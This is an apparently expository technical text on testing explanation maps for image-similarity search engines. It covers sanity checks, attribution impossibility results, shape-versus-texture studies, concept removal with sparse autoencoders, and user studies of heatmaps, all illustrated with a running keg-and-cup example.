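A map of a trained network should change when someone destroys what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map with random weights as with trained ones. Such a map can't help find an error in the network because it barely depends on the network.

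With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of the network, because the method multiplies gradients by the image. But the randomization scrambled the signs of the attributions. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once when the researchers kept the signs, but stayed high when they compared absolute values. If software displays only the strength of each region, people inspecting the map can't see the part that depends on the model.

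In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels and again compared the maps. Applying this test to a search engine would mean retraining it on shuffled pairs, which few companies would pay for, whereas randomising the weights takes minutes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the layer-by-layer version of the weight randomisation test to a transformer designed to be easier to interpret, and found that its maps changed substantially.

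Some researchers later used the test to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is a mistake. Pure noise gets an excellent score because two noisy maps never resemble each other, but a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so the lake should stay blank on the map. In the paper's occlusion test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods that do better under randomisation.

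The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a test on images built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because its maps marked the object that determined the label and differed from the maps of a random network. The original failure may therefore be partly due to using photographs in which a single object fills the frame. Most shops photograph their products this way too.

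Weight randomisation is best used to reject maps, because a map that changes when the weights are randomised may still be wrong. If the signed map of the keg looks the same after every layer has been randomised, it describes the photograph rather than the model.

### Models with a known answer

Maps are hard to test on real networks because nobody knows what the right map looks like. One solution is to build a model whose workings are known. Hamilton and colleagues made a similarity model ignore the left half of one image by setting that half of the feature map to zero before pooling. Grad-CAM still marked the left half, while Shapley values and integrated gradients on the same features correctly left it blank.

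The second keg from the running example shows how this happens. Suppose the patch with the valve has no effect on the engine's score, so the body's true share of the score is 2 and the valve's is 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over both patches before applying it. This spreads the body's gradient onto the valve, so both patches get a value of 1.

This failure depends on how the engine pools its features. With ordinary average pooling, every location in the final feature map has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging the gradients. With attention pooling, the gradients differ between locations, and averaging them can lead Grad-CAM to mark a region to which the engine gave almost no weight.

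Eberle and colleagues ran a similar test on second-order methods. They wrote a program that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits, so the correct table of pairs is known. They then trained a small neural network to reproduce the program's output almost exactly, and compared each method's table for the network with the correct one. Multiplying the squared inputs couldn't distinguish matching digits from others, because it ignores the network's output. Multiplying second derivatives by the inputs came closer but added spurious negative entries, most of which BiLRP removed.

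The BiLRP result is encouraging but limited. The researchers chose the γ that worked best on this task, 0.09, and later used values up to 0.5 for photographs, where they had no right answer to check the choice against. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units, which makes it far smaller than an image encoder.

Grids of pictures offer a rough equivalent for large models. *DAVE* (2026) tests vision transformers by checking whether a map points to the correct picture in a grid. Like earlier studies, it excludes cases where a method assigns no positive values anywhere in the grid. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but an engineer diagnosing a real mistake should count a blank map as a failure of the method.

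The half-blind model is the easiest of these tests to copy. An engineer with access to the feature map can set half of it to zero inside the scoring function, run the mapping software and check that the resulting map is blank over that half. This tests the software and the method together, with the company's own encoder. It can't show whether a patch vector reflects the pixels beneath it, because the zeros come after the layers that mix information between patches.

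### Objections to covering parts of an image

The most common objection to deletion tests is that a photo of a keg with grey squares over it is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the network reacts to the squares themselves rather than because the squares hide evidence it was using.

Kelly and colleagues found that their 15 classifiers kept their original answers with, on average, only 5 to 25 percent of the pixels visible and the rest set to zero. They take this as a sign that the models handle such images sensibly, which would weaken the objection. But their software searched for pixel sets that preserve the answer, so the result doesn't show that a network handles arbitrary masks sensibly. They also note that the model's confidence in these answers is sometimes very low.

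Another response is to hide less of the image. Baniecki and colleagues found that fitting their explanation to inputs with each region visible 70 percent of the time made it more accurate when less than half of the input was missing. Fitting it at 30 percent visibility made it more accurate for heavily masked inputs. A search diagnosis usually concerns small changes to an ordinary photograph, which favours the 70 percent setting.

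The most convincing reply is to make a realistic change instead of using masks. Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in a caption with a plausible alternative that wasn't in the picture. In 100 hand-checked examples, CLIP's score fell in 95.2 percent of cases, and the contribution linking the word to the original object fell equally often. With automatically generated captions, the score fell in 89.1 percent of cases and the contribution in 74.1 percent. Photographs are harder to edit realistically than captions, but the face recognition test described earlier used image-generating software to do it, and similar edits are the natural way to test for a shape match.

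A related objection is that the test's result depends on the fill. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, examines how much one method's maps differ when the masks and fills change. It cites earlier work in which changing only the size of the grey square moved the focus of the heatmap. A map has an advantage if the test uses the same fill that produced it, and the Shapley methods may have had this advantage in Hamilton and colleagues' comparison.

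*Learn to Rank* (2026) reduces this dependence by averaging each test over three fills: black, the mean colour and blur. The average is fairer for comparing methods, but it can hide a region that raises the score under one fill and lowers it under another. Keeping the three results separate is better for diagnosing a single mistake.

### When methods disagree

Two maps of the same pair often conflict, which seems to undermine both. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that many people treat as interchangeable.

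Much of this disagreement is only apparent, because the methods measure different things. Occlusion measures how much the score drops when the cup's body is deleted, for example, while Grad-CAM reflects the effect of strengthening it slightly, so their values should differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a conflict is informative only if both methods use the same rule for scoring partial images, the same baseline, the same path from that baseline and the same distribution of masks. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail. In image search, a common mistake would be comparing a map of the cosine with a map of the dot product, or a map made from 49 cells with one made from single pixels.

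Some disagreement remains after these checks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof in Lean that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on there being several equally good models that use the features differently. Neighbouring patches of a keg are strongly correlated, and one trained network may rely on the left edge where another relies on the right. A map of the deployed engine can still be accurate for that engine, but it may not hold after retraining.

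Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that their maps describe the model. Two gradient methods can share a fault, and two methods that multiply by the image can both trace its outline. When methods disagree about a region, changing that region and measuring the margin is a better test than counting how many methods mark it.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A deeper objection is that some maps can't support the conclusions people draw from them, even when the software works perfectly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for a large class of methods, under three conditions:

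- The method is complete, which is another name for the efficiency axiom, and linear, which here means that features that don't interact each get the share they would get alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy both.
- The possible models include functions made of straight pieces with arbitrary bends, as neural networks do.
- The baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. A black image does, if the question is about making a keg slightly brighter.

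Under these conditions, a feature's share can't show how the model behaves near the actual image. Suppose someone uses the share to decide whether the score would rise or fall with more brightness. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting a rise when there is one, and specificity the chance of not reporting a rise when there is none, both for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

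specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip, which ignores the model, reaches the same limit with ½ + ½.

A model whose only input is brightness shows why. Suppose the score is 0 for a black image and 1 for the photograph of the keg. Completeness then fixes brightness's share at 1. The share is the same whether the score climbs steadily from 0 to 1, so that a brighter keg would score higher, or climbs to 2 and comes back down to 1, so that a brighter keg would score lower. The proof shows more generally that for any share and any local behaviour, some model has both.

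The theorem therefore shows that two common readings of a map can be wrong: that a positive share means strengthening the feature would raise the score, and that a share of zero means the feature is irrelevant. The theorem concerns the worst case, but the problem also arises on average. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of one-variable polynomials, the sign of the share gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

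They trained ten networks on each of three small image collections and tried to infer from the maps how the output would respond to changes in single pixels. Inferences from Shapley values, integrated gradients, plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME were all close to random guessing. Single pixels are a harsh test because changing one barely affects a photograph. The maps might do better with something as large as a keg's valve, but the experiments don't show whether they would.

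The theorem still allows some uses of a map. If the model is linear, the shares describe it exactly. An engine with average pooling and a dot product is linear in the result's patch vectors when the query stays fixed, so a search activation map correctly predicts how changing those vectors would change the score. It is not guaranteed to predict the effect of changing the pixels, because the network that turns pixels into vectors is far from linear. A share can also accurately summarize how the score differs from the baseline, but it is a mistake to use it to predict the effect of a different change.

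Forecasts are available by running the model. To find out whether a feature matters, Bilodeau and colleagues change it at random n times and report an effect if any change moves the output by more than a chosen amount ε. This never raises a false alarm, and for a single feature it finds a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))ⁿ

where δ is the largest change allowed and L limits how steeply the output can vary. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough to exceed 90 percent. The number grows exponentially with the number of features, and for ten pixels that vary independently it is about 20,000.

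An engineer can't test every combination of pixels in the keg photograph, so the tests have to be narrow. For example, the engineer can use a map to decide that the valve is worth testing, then make the valve more visible in 20 steps and record the margin each time. This takes 20 passes through the network and shows whether the margin changed over that range.

### A minimum set of checks

Two checks concern the method and need repeating only when the engine or the mapping software changes:

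1. Hide half of the feature map from the scoring function and confirm that the map leaves that half blank.
2. Replace all the network's weights with random numbers and confirm that the signed map changes.

Two more apply to each map that someone intends to act on:

3. If the method promises a total, compare it with the sum of the shares. For a margin map, the total is the margin minus its value under the baseline.
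4. Cover the regions of the query that the map credits with the mistake, and measure the margin. Repeat this with at least two fills, including one that the map didn't use. Then cover 100 random selections of the same area for comparison.

The random selections should come from the object as well as the background. Covering almost any part of the keg will probably matter more than covering the wall behind it, so a map that only highlights the keg would score better than selections drawn from the whole picture. With two fills, the fourth check takes about 200 passes through the network, because the embeddings of the two results don't change.

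An engineer should discard the map if covering the regions it marks lowers the margin no more than covering a typical random part of the object does. The engineer should also discard it if randomising the model's weights barely changes it, however closely it follows the outline of the keg.

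## Testing whether shape caused the match

A faithful map of the margin shows which regions put the cup ahead of the second keg, but it can't show which property of those regions mattered. In the running example, the query's body contributes 4 to the margin, with 6 from the outline channel and −2 from the metal channel. No pixel map can separate the two because both come from the same pixels.

A real engine's channels have no labels, so the first channel could respond to gloss instead of an upright outline. If the query keg and the cup were shiny and the second keg dull, every vector, score and map would be the same, but the diagnosis would be that the engine confuses shiny objects, and shape might have played no part.

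An engineer can distinguish between the two explanations by editing the pictures. Suppose the cup's surface is made matte but its outline is kept. If the outline caused the match, the cup's score should stay at 5. If the gloss did, the body's vector should drop to (0, 0, 0), leaving an average of (0, 0, −1) and a score of −1. Turning the cup into a shallow dish but keeping its shine should have the opposite results: the score should drop if the outline caused the match and hold if the gloss did. Both edits are necessary because the channel might respond to a feature that needs both properties, such as the tall highlight on a shiny cylinder.

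| Version of the cup | Score if the channel responds to outline | Score if it responds to gloss | Score if it responds to a tall highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Matte, same outline | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Shiny, reshaped into a dish | −1 | 5 | −1 |

With the matte edit alone, an engineer would mistake the highlight for gloss, and with the dish edit alone, for outline.

### Outline, arrangement, pose and framing

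"Shape" is too broad a diagnosis to act on. Two photographs can match because their objects have similar outlines, have parts in the same places, are the same way up, or fill the same part of the frame.

In the running example, the cup's lead depends on the second keg's pose. If standing that keg up gave its body a 4 in the outline channel, like the query's, its average would become (2, 2, 2) and its score would rise to 8, above the cup's 5.

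*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests the arrangement of parts separately from texture. It uses pairs of generated pictures made from the same 16 square patches, which form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it names both objects correctly, so recognising the patches isn't enough, and guessing succeeds less than 2 percent of the time. A SigLIP image-text encoder got 77.8 percent of the pairs right, and a DINOv2 model got 61.1 percent. A vision transformer trained on category labels got 23.6 percent, although it was about as accurate as the SigLIP model on ordinary photographs.

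The difference seems to depend on how far information travels within the network. When Doshi and colleagues let each patch in DINOv2's middle layers exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, the model's score dropped sharply. Blocking the nearby patches instead made little difference. An engine with average pooling ignores the order of the patch vectors, so the arrangement of a keg's parts can affect its score only if each patch vector already contains information about distant patches.

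An encoder that does well on this test can probably represent the difference between a valve on top and a handle at the side. The test doesn't show how much that difference affects a similarity score.

### Shape and texture in classifiers

Most research on shape and texture concerns classifiers. In the best-known experiment, from 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues created cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They tested convolutional networks, an older design that builds features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks mostly chose the category that matched the texture, whereas people mostly chose the one that matched the shape.

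The test set contains 1,280 images in 16 categories, and its measure of shape bias is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Kim, Lee and colleagues found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that many of the cue-conflict images are hard to recognise at all. When convolutional networks could choose from all of ImageNet's categories, they named the shape correctly 4 percent of the time and the texture 21 percent. Shape bias hides these failures because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent.

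Kim and colleagues built a cleaner set of 6,000 images. The shape cues come from ten kinds of object that people recognise by form, such as clocks, and the texture cues from ten that people recognise by surface, such as strawberries. They also replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the rank of the correct category among the network's guesses. The texture preference of the convolutional network ResNet-50 was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. All six larger OpenCLIP and DINOv2 encoders they tested preferred shape on the new images. But the shape and texture cues come from different categories, so part of any preference may reflect how well a network recognises some categories compared with others.

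Another approach is to remove one property at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, disrupted shape by cutting photographs into squares and shuffling them. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall form, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts. They removed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

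| Viewer | Shuffled 3 by 3 | Shuffled 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The pattern also depends on the type of image. Networks trained on aerial photographs lost much more accuracy when the filter removed texture, and many of those trained on medical images depended heavily on colour.

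A year later, a second group reached the opposite conclusion about shape and texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may simply destroy more useful information than smoothing does. They therefore measured the damage from each edit with simple image features that don't depend on the networks under test. If J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage is

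damage = 1 − J(edited images) / J(original images)

An edit that lowers J from 2 to 1.5, for example, has a damage of 0.25. Among edits with similar damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

The matching may not be the only reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the edits. They replaced shuffling with a smooth warp and used Gaussian blur. Gaussian blur weakens outlines as well as surfaces. Burgert and colleagues found that it preserved 66 percent of the shape information, compared with 80 percent for the bilateral filter.

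Because the results depend so much on the choice of edit, a general claim such as "convolutional networks prefer texture" is weak evidence about any single search mistake. Experiments that remove a property measure how much a network depends on it, while cue-conflict images test which property determines the network's output when two disagree. The keg and the cup are an example of cue conflict, because the cup shares the query's outline and the second keg shares its metal.

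### Whether the findings carry over to search

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, ran an experiment with the same structure as the keg and the cup. They compared one image with two others, one with the same shape and one with the same texture, and recorded which was closer by cosine similarity. On the original cue-conflict images, ResNet-50 picked the shape match in 2 percent of trials, whereas the classification test had given a shape bias of about 20 percent.

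In cue-conflict images, the texture covers the whole picture, including the background. When Tartaglini and colleagues gradually replaced the background with white, every model chose the shape match more often. On a fully white background, CLIP and other vision transformers picked the shape match in 70 to 80 percent of trials, and ResNet-50 did so slightly more than half the time. The supervised models showed a similar pattern when the researchers repeated the classification test on these images. The direction of a classification result therefore seems to carry over to embeddings, but the percentages don't.

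The size and position of the objects also affected how often models matched by shape. With centred objects at a fifth of their original size, every model chose the shape match at least 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 100 percent at full size. Even a ResNet-50 with random weights strongly preferred shape when the objects were centred, possibly because their pixels overlapped. Its rate of shape matches fell to about chance when the researchers used unfamiliar shapes and placed them at random. Shops usually photograph products in the middle of a white background, the arrangement that most favoured shape in these experiments.

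The shape matches in the cue-conflict images had identical outlines because they came from the same source picture, whereas a cup's outline only resembles a keg's.

Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether embeddings still match a shape when other things change. For each picture, DINOv2 and CLIP had to rank another picture with the same shape above two others by cosine similarity, so guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The flat shapes were cut-outs from photographs, and the solid objects were computer renderings.

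| What changed between the two pictures of a shape | DINOv2, % correct | CLIP, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flat shape: plain colours | 99 | 98 |
| Flat shape: plain colours and rotation | 94 | 76 |
| Flat shape: textures of shape and background | 42 | 48 |
| Solid object: material | 96 | 91 |
| Solid object: orientation | 88 | 79 |
| Solid object: orientation, material and background | 73 | 55 |

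The solid objects are closer to product photographs, and changing their orientation hurt matching more than changing their material. Pose is therefore a plausible reason for the second keg's low score. In a separate test, the models had to match a material across different objects in the same setting. DINOv2 was right 48 percent of the time and CLIP 68 percent. Both models did worse on this test than at matching an object whose material had changed.

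In the tests with flat shapes, busy textures on both the shape and the background pushed both models' performance most of the way towards chance, even though the outline hadn't changed. A drop after a texture swap in a photograph may therefore mean that the new pattern obscured the outline, so plain finishes make a better first test than patterned ones.

Neither study measured cosine matching in newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 or DINOv3, and neither used an engine fine-tuned on a shop's own products, so an engineer has to test the deployed engine.

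### A test for the keg and the cup

The test uses several edits, each of which should change only one property. Almost any edit moves the margin a little, so it helps to write down the predictions first. The table gives the margin each explanation predicts in the running example, where the margin starts at 1. The silhouettes in the first row have no surface detail, so the metal and the valve disappear from all three pictures.

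| Edit | Margin if the cause is an upright outline | Margin if the cause is gloss |
|---|---|---|
| Fill all three objects with the same matte grey | 6 | 0 |
| Make the cup matte, keep its outline | 1 | −5 |
| Reshape the cup into a dish, keep its shine | −5 | 1 |
| Lay the cup on its side | −5 | 1 |
| Stand the second keg upright | −3 | 1 |
| Shrink the cup or move it within the frame | 1 | 1 |

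The outline explanation fails if the matte cup loses its lead, the dish keeps its lead, or the silhouettes score about the same. A change in the last row would suggest that framing affected the scores. If the cup still outscores the keg when the keg is upright, the keg's pose doesn't explain the mistake.

Testing whether the arrangement of parts caused the match requires a separate edit. Doshi and colleagues describe an earlier method that cuts a silhouette in half horizontally and flips the lower half, which preserves the local parts of the outline but disrupts the overall shape. This wouldn't work for a keg, because flipping half of a symmetrical outline leaves it unchanged. It would be better to move a part that lies inside the outline, such as a label or a recessed valve.

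Editing software can leave traces that affect the score, so every edit needs a control. One control is to process the cup image in the same software without changing the cup's shape or finish. If that alone lowers the score by 2, a drop of 2 after the matte edit can't be attributed to the change in finish. Unedited images of other objects can also serve as controls. A tall ceramic vase with a dull glaze has an upright outline but no shine, and a steel mixing bowl has shine but no upright outline. If outline caused the match, the vase should score well against the keg and the bowl should score badly. The opposite should happen if gloss caused it.

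It also helps to check that each edit changed what it was meant to change, but standard measures of edge structure can be misleading. When Jiang and colleagues shifted a photograph sideways by five pixels, two such measures dropped sharply, although the object was as recognisable as before. To compare the sizes of a shape effect and a texture effect, an engineer also needs edits of similar strength, and Jiang and colleagues' damage formula is one option for matching them. Unequal strength has less effect on the sign of the change in a single pair.

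One keg and one cup aren't enough to show whether shape caused the match, because the cup may be unusual in some other way. With 20 mistakes of the same kind, each involving different objects, the engineer can count how often the margin falls after each edit. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 15 of the 20 margins would move in the same direction only about 4 percent of the time. Twenty photographs of the same cup don't count as 20 cases, since they share whatever is unusual about it.

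### Pairing a map with an attribute

Some methods try to name the property directly. Plummer and colleagues developed SANE (Salient Attributes for Network Explanation) because a map alone can be uninformative. In one example, they compare a ring with a necklace. The map marks the necklace, the only object in the picture, but the useful information is that both pieces have a similar colour.

SANE chooses from a fixed list of attributes, such as "golden" or "striped", and ranks them by

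φ₁ · confidence + φ₂ · overlap + φ₃ · prior

The confidence measures how likely the attribute is to appear in the image. The overlap compares the region where a separate network detects the attribute with the region marked by the similarity map. The prior measures how much the attribute generally matters to the similarity model and is the same for every pair of images. The researchers set the three weights φ on held-out data.

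To test the choice of attribute, Plummer and colleagues replaced the image with others that lacked the attribute but were otherwise as similar as possible. For a striped shirt, they looked for similar shirts without stripes. No replacement differs in only one respect, so they averaged over several. An engineer with a large catalogue can likewise find a matte cup of the same form, which avoids editing artefacts.

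Removing SANE's chosen attribute lowered the similarity score by 11.8 percent on fashion images and 24.1 percent on animal photographs, compared with 6.3 and 8.5 percent for a random attribute. When the attributes were ranked by the prior alone, which does not depend on which two images are being compared, the drops were 8.5 and 22.0 percent. The prior therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement over a random choice on the animal photographs.

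SANE would also struggle with the keg and the cup. "Cylindrical" and "shiny" both apply to the whole body of the cup, so they would overlap with the map about equally. SANE would then choose between them using the attribute detector's confidence and the general prior, neither of which measures what raised this score. The method also can't name a property that isn't on its list.

### Removing concepts from the embedding

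Roberts and colleagues look for properties in the embedding itself, without a list of attributes. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few directions in a large dictionary:

a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_c v_c

Each direction v is a candidate concept, and u measures how strongly it is present in the image. Removing concept k from an embedding a means subtracting u_k v_k. If a∖k and b∖k are the embeddings without that concept, its importance for the similarity score s is

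e(k) = [s(a, b) − s(a∖k, b)] + [s(a, b) − s(a, b∖k)]

If the concepts were the three channels of the running example, the outline's importance for the keg and the cup would be 6 + 6 = 12, the metal's 0 and the valve's −2. These add up to 10, which is twice the score of 5. Roberts and colleagues prove that this holds for any dot product when the dictionary rebuilds the embeddings exactly. Subtracting the second keg's values from these and halving the results gives each channel's contribution to the margin (6, −2 and −3), which a pixel map can't provide.

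They tested the removals on four-picture collages, where the concepts are the pictured objects. Removing a concept that two collages shared lowered their cosine similarity in 91 to 95 percent of pairs. They also swapped concepts between two collages' embeddings, which should leave the similarity score unchanged. The score typically stayed within 10 percent of its original value, even when the collages differed in six images. On photographs of clothing, removing a concept disturbed the embeddings less than masking pixels did, once the dictionary had about 200 concepts.

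In another test, a linear regression predicted the similarity scores of new pairs from the importances of 1,500 concepts. For cosine similarity, the predictions explained 94 percent of the variation in the scores, compared with 73 percent for importances obtained by blurring the image. This is weaker evidence than it appears because, for a dot product, the importances add up to twice the score by definition. Good predictions therefore mainly show that the dictionary rebuilds the embeddings well.

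With 2,000 concepts, the predictions became worse than guessing the average score. Overfitting is a likely cause, since the regression had only 2,400 training pairs for 2,000 coefficients. The failure doesn't necessarily mean that the concepts were bad.

### How far to trust a concept's name

A sparse autoencoder produces numbered directions, which people then name. To name a concept, Roberts and colleagues looked at the four image patches that activated it most. They called concept 1184 "stripes" because the patches showed stripes and the concept's heatmap followed the stripes on a shirt. Other important concepts included a neckline and what seemed to be the contrast between a garment and its background.

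The images that activate a concept most strongly can show only part of what it responds to. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a concept in SigLIP that responds to the shape of a star, but also to the written word "star" and to some of that word's letters on a bottle cap. An engineer who had seen only the star shapes would have called it a shape concept. A concept that seems to represent a keg's outline could likewise respond to the brewery's name.

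Concepts can also overlap. When Roberts and colleagues removed "truck" from a collage, its similarity to a second collage fell, even though the second contained a car and no truck. Trucks and cars both have wheels and windows, so removing "truck" also removed some of the evidence they share. The researchers attribute this partly to their small dictionary of ten concepts, but they expect similar overlaps in practice. For the keg and the cup, removing "metal container" might also remove some of the upright outline.

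The method also assumes that an embedding is a simple sum of concepts, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss similarities that depend on relations between things. One such relation is whether a valve sits on top of a body or at its side. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* does, however, report some geometric concepts in DINOv2, including ones for corners and for the brim of a dome.

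The engineer can also use the edited photographs to check a concept's name directly, by recording the concept's strength u instead of the margin for the original cup, the matte cup, the dish and the cup on its side. The name "upright outline" fits if u stays about the same for the matte cup and drops for the dish and the cup on its side. If u also drops when the engineer erases the lettering from the cup, the concept is at least partly about the words.

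## Whether maps help people find the error

Every method so far relies on someone drawing a conclusion from a map or a table. Even an accurate map is useful only if it helps that person understand the engine better than the pictures and scores alone would. Researchers have tested this by asking people to find more of the right images, spot a model's wrong answers or predict what it will do next. The benefits have mostly been small or uncertain, and in a few experiments people did worse with a map than without one.

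### Searching with and without maps

Vasu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval*, had 476 online workers use an image search engine. The workers marked results as relevant or irrelevant, and a small classifier learned from those marks and re-ranked the images. In some searches, each result came with a map made by Dong and colleagues' occlusion method. The researchers expected users to avoid marking an image as relevant if its map highlighted the wrong object, which would give the engine better examples to learn from.

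Each worker searched once with maps and once without, in random order and for different types of object. The task was to find at least 12 more images of the object in the query, such as a fork or a toaster, among about 123,000 photographs.

| | Without maps | With maps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct images found, cluttered scenes | 17.7 | 18.9 | +6.5% (p = 0.09) |
| Correct images found, small objects | 17.9 | 18.6 | +3.9% (p = 0.18) |
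| Seconds per search, cluttered scenes | 441 | 589 | +33.6% |
| Seconds per search, small objects | 491 | 626 | +27.3% |

The first result is significant only at the researchers' threshold of 0.1, not at the usual 0.05. Uncluttered scenes showed no gain. The researchers picked the 24 object types after a pilot suggested that maps help more in varied scenes, so the benefit in ordinary searches could be smaller. Because using the maps took extra time, people in cluttered scenes found about 1.9 correct images a minute with maps and 2.4 without.

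The workers' opinions were more favourable. Of those asked, 83 percent agreed at least slightly that the maps helped them understand how the system "thinks". But while 58 percent of one group said they would rather repeat the task with maps, 60 percent of another preferred to repeat it without them. Nobody asked the workers why a particular wrong image had ranked highly, so the study doesn't show whether they understood the system as they believed they did.

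*Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that is closer to comparing a keg with a cup, because people had to decide whether two similar pictures matched. They used TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts fighting human trafficking identify hotel rooms. The researchers recruited 54 people on a college campus and gave a random group of them a button that displayed a heatmap for any pair of images. Each person tried to identify the hotel in two easy photographs and two hard ones, and scored 1 for ranking the right hotel first, ½ for ranking it second, and so on.

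Nearly everyone got the easy photographs right. On the hard ones, the average score was 0.69 with heatmaps and 0.63 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis left out seven people who had the heatmap button but never used it, so the two groups were no longer strictly randomly assigned. Only 19 heatmap users remained, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

The participants' descriptions of how they used the heatmaps are more revealing. Ten of the 19 had shown a good understanding of image search beforehand, and three of those ten used the heatmap to check a judgement they had already made. One looked at the headboard and lamps first, then used the heatmap "to confirm my thoughts". Another opened it only when they couldn't tell why an image had ranked highly, as an engineer diagnosing a mistake would. The experiment didn't measure whether using the heatmap this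 way worked.

### What InfoCIR offers

*InfoCIR*, a dashboard published in February 2026, is meant to help developers work out why a search returned the wrong images. A typical search combines a photograph of a green apple with the words "a red apple". If the results still show green apples, the developer can see which categories dominate the results, where the results lie on a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, and which image regions and words influenced the score. A language model suggests new wordings, and a coloured grid shows how each one moves the original results up or down the ranking.

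The researchers measured a benefit, but only for the dashboard as a whole. Eight master's students in artificial intelligence each had five minutes to bring a cartoon porcupine or Boston terrier into the top three results, starting from a realistic photograph. Three of the eight succeeded with only the search box and the results, and seven succeeded with the full dashboard. The average time fell from 277 to 133 seconds. Everyone used the plain version first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

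The heatmap probably contributed little to this result. Five of the eight students said the suggested wordings were the most helpful feature. They used the heatmap mostly to check that the engine was responding to the main object, and one said it "takes too much time to deal with". The grid of ranking changes may be more useful for the keg and the cup. If it compared edited pictures instead of new wordings, it could show how each edit moved the two results in the ranking.

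### Spotting a classifier's mistakes

Studies of classifiers test more directly whether people can recognise an error. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people a photograph, a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images with that label. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

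| Extra information | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation (a masking method) | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most prominent object, made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The most troubling result for heatmaps is in the fourth row, where a map with no information about the classifier helped people about as much as Grad-CAM did. One reason may be that heatmaps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong. Example images helped with everyday photographs but hurt with dog breeds, where the examples often looked almost identical to the dog being classified. Machine learning experts also did better on everyday photographs with examples (76.7 percent) than with Grad-CAM (68.0 percent), but only eleven experts took part, six in one group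 and five in the other.

The same study found only a weak correlation, never above 0.22, between how well a heatmap located the object and how accurate people were when they used it. *HIVE* (2021) similarly found almost no correlation between location accuracy and people's confidence in a prediction. The bird-location scores that researchers use to compare mapping methods are therefore a poor guide to which map an engineer should look at.

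Maps that link regions of two images have done better, at least on a hard task. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two classifiers that compare a photograph with training images by their five best-matching pairs of patches. They showed one group these pairs as boxes on the images and hid the boxes from a separate group. They used five pairs because nine or more had made the display too dense to interpret in early trials.

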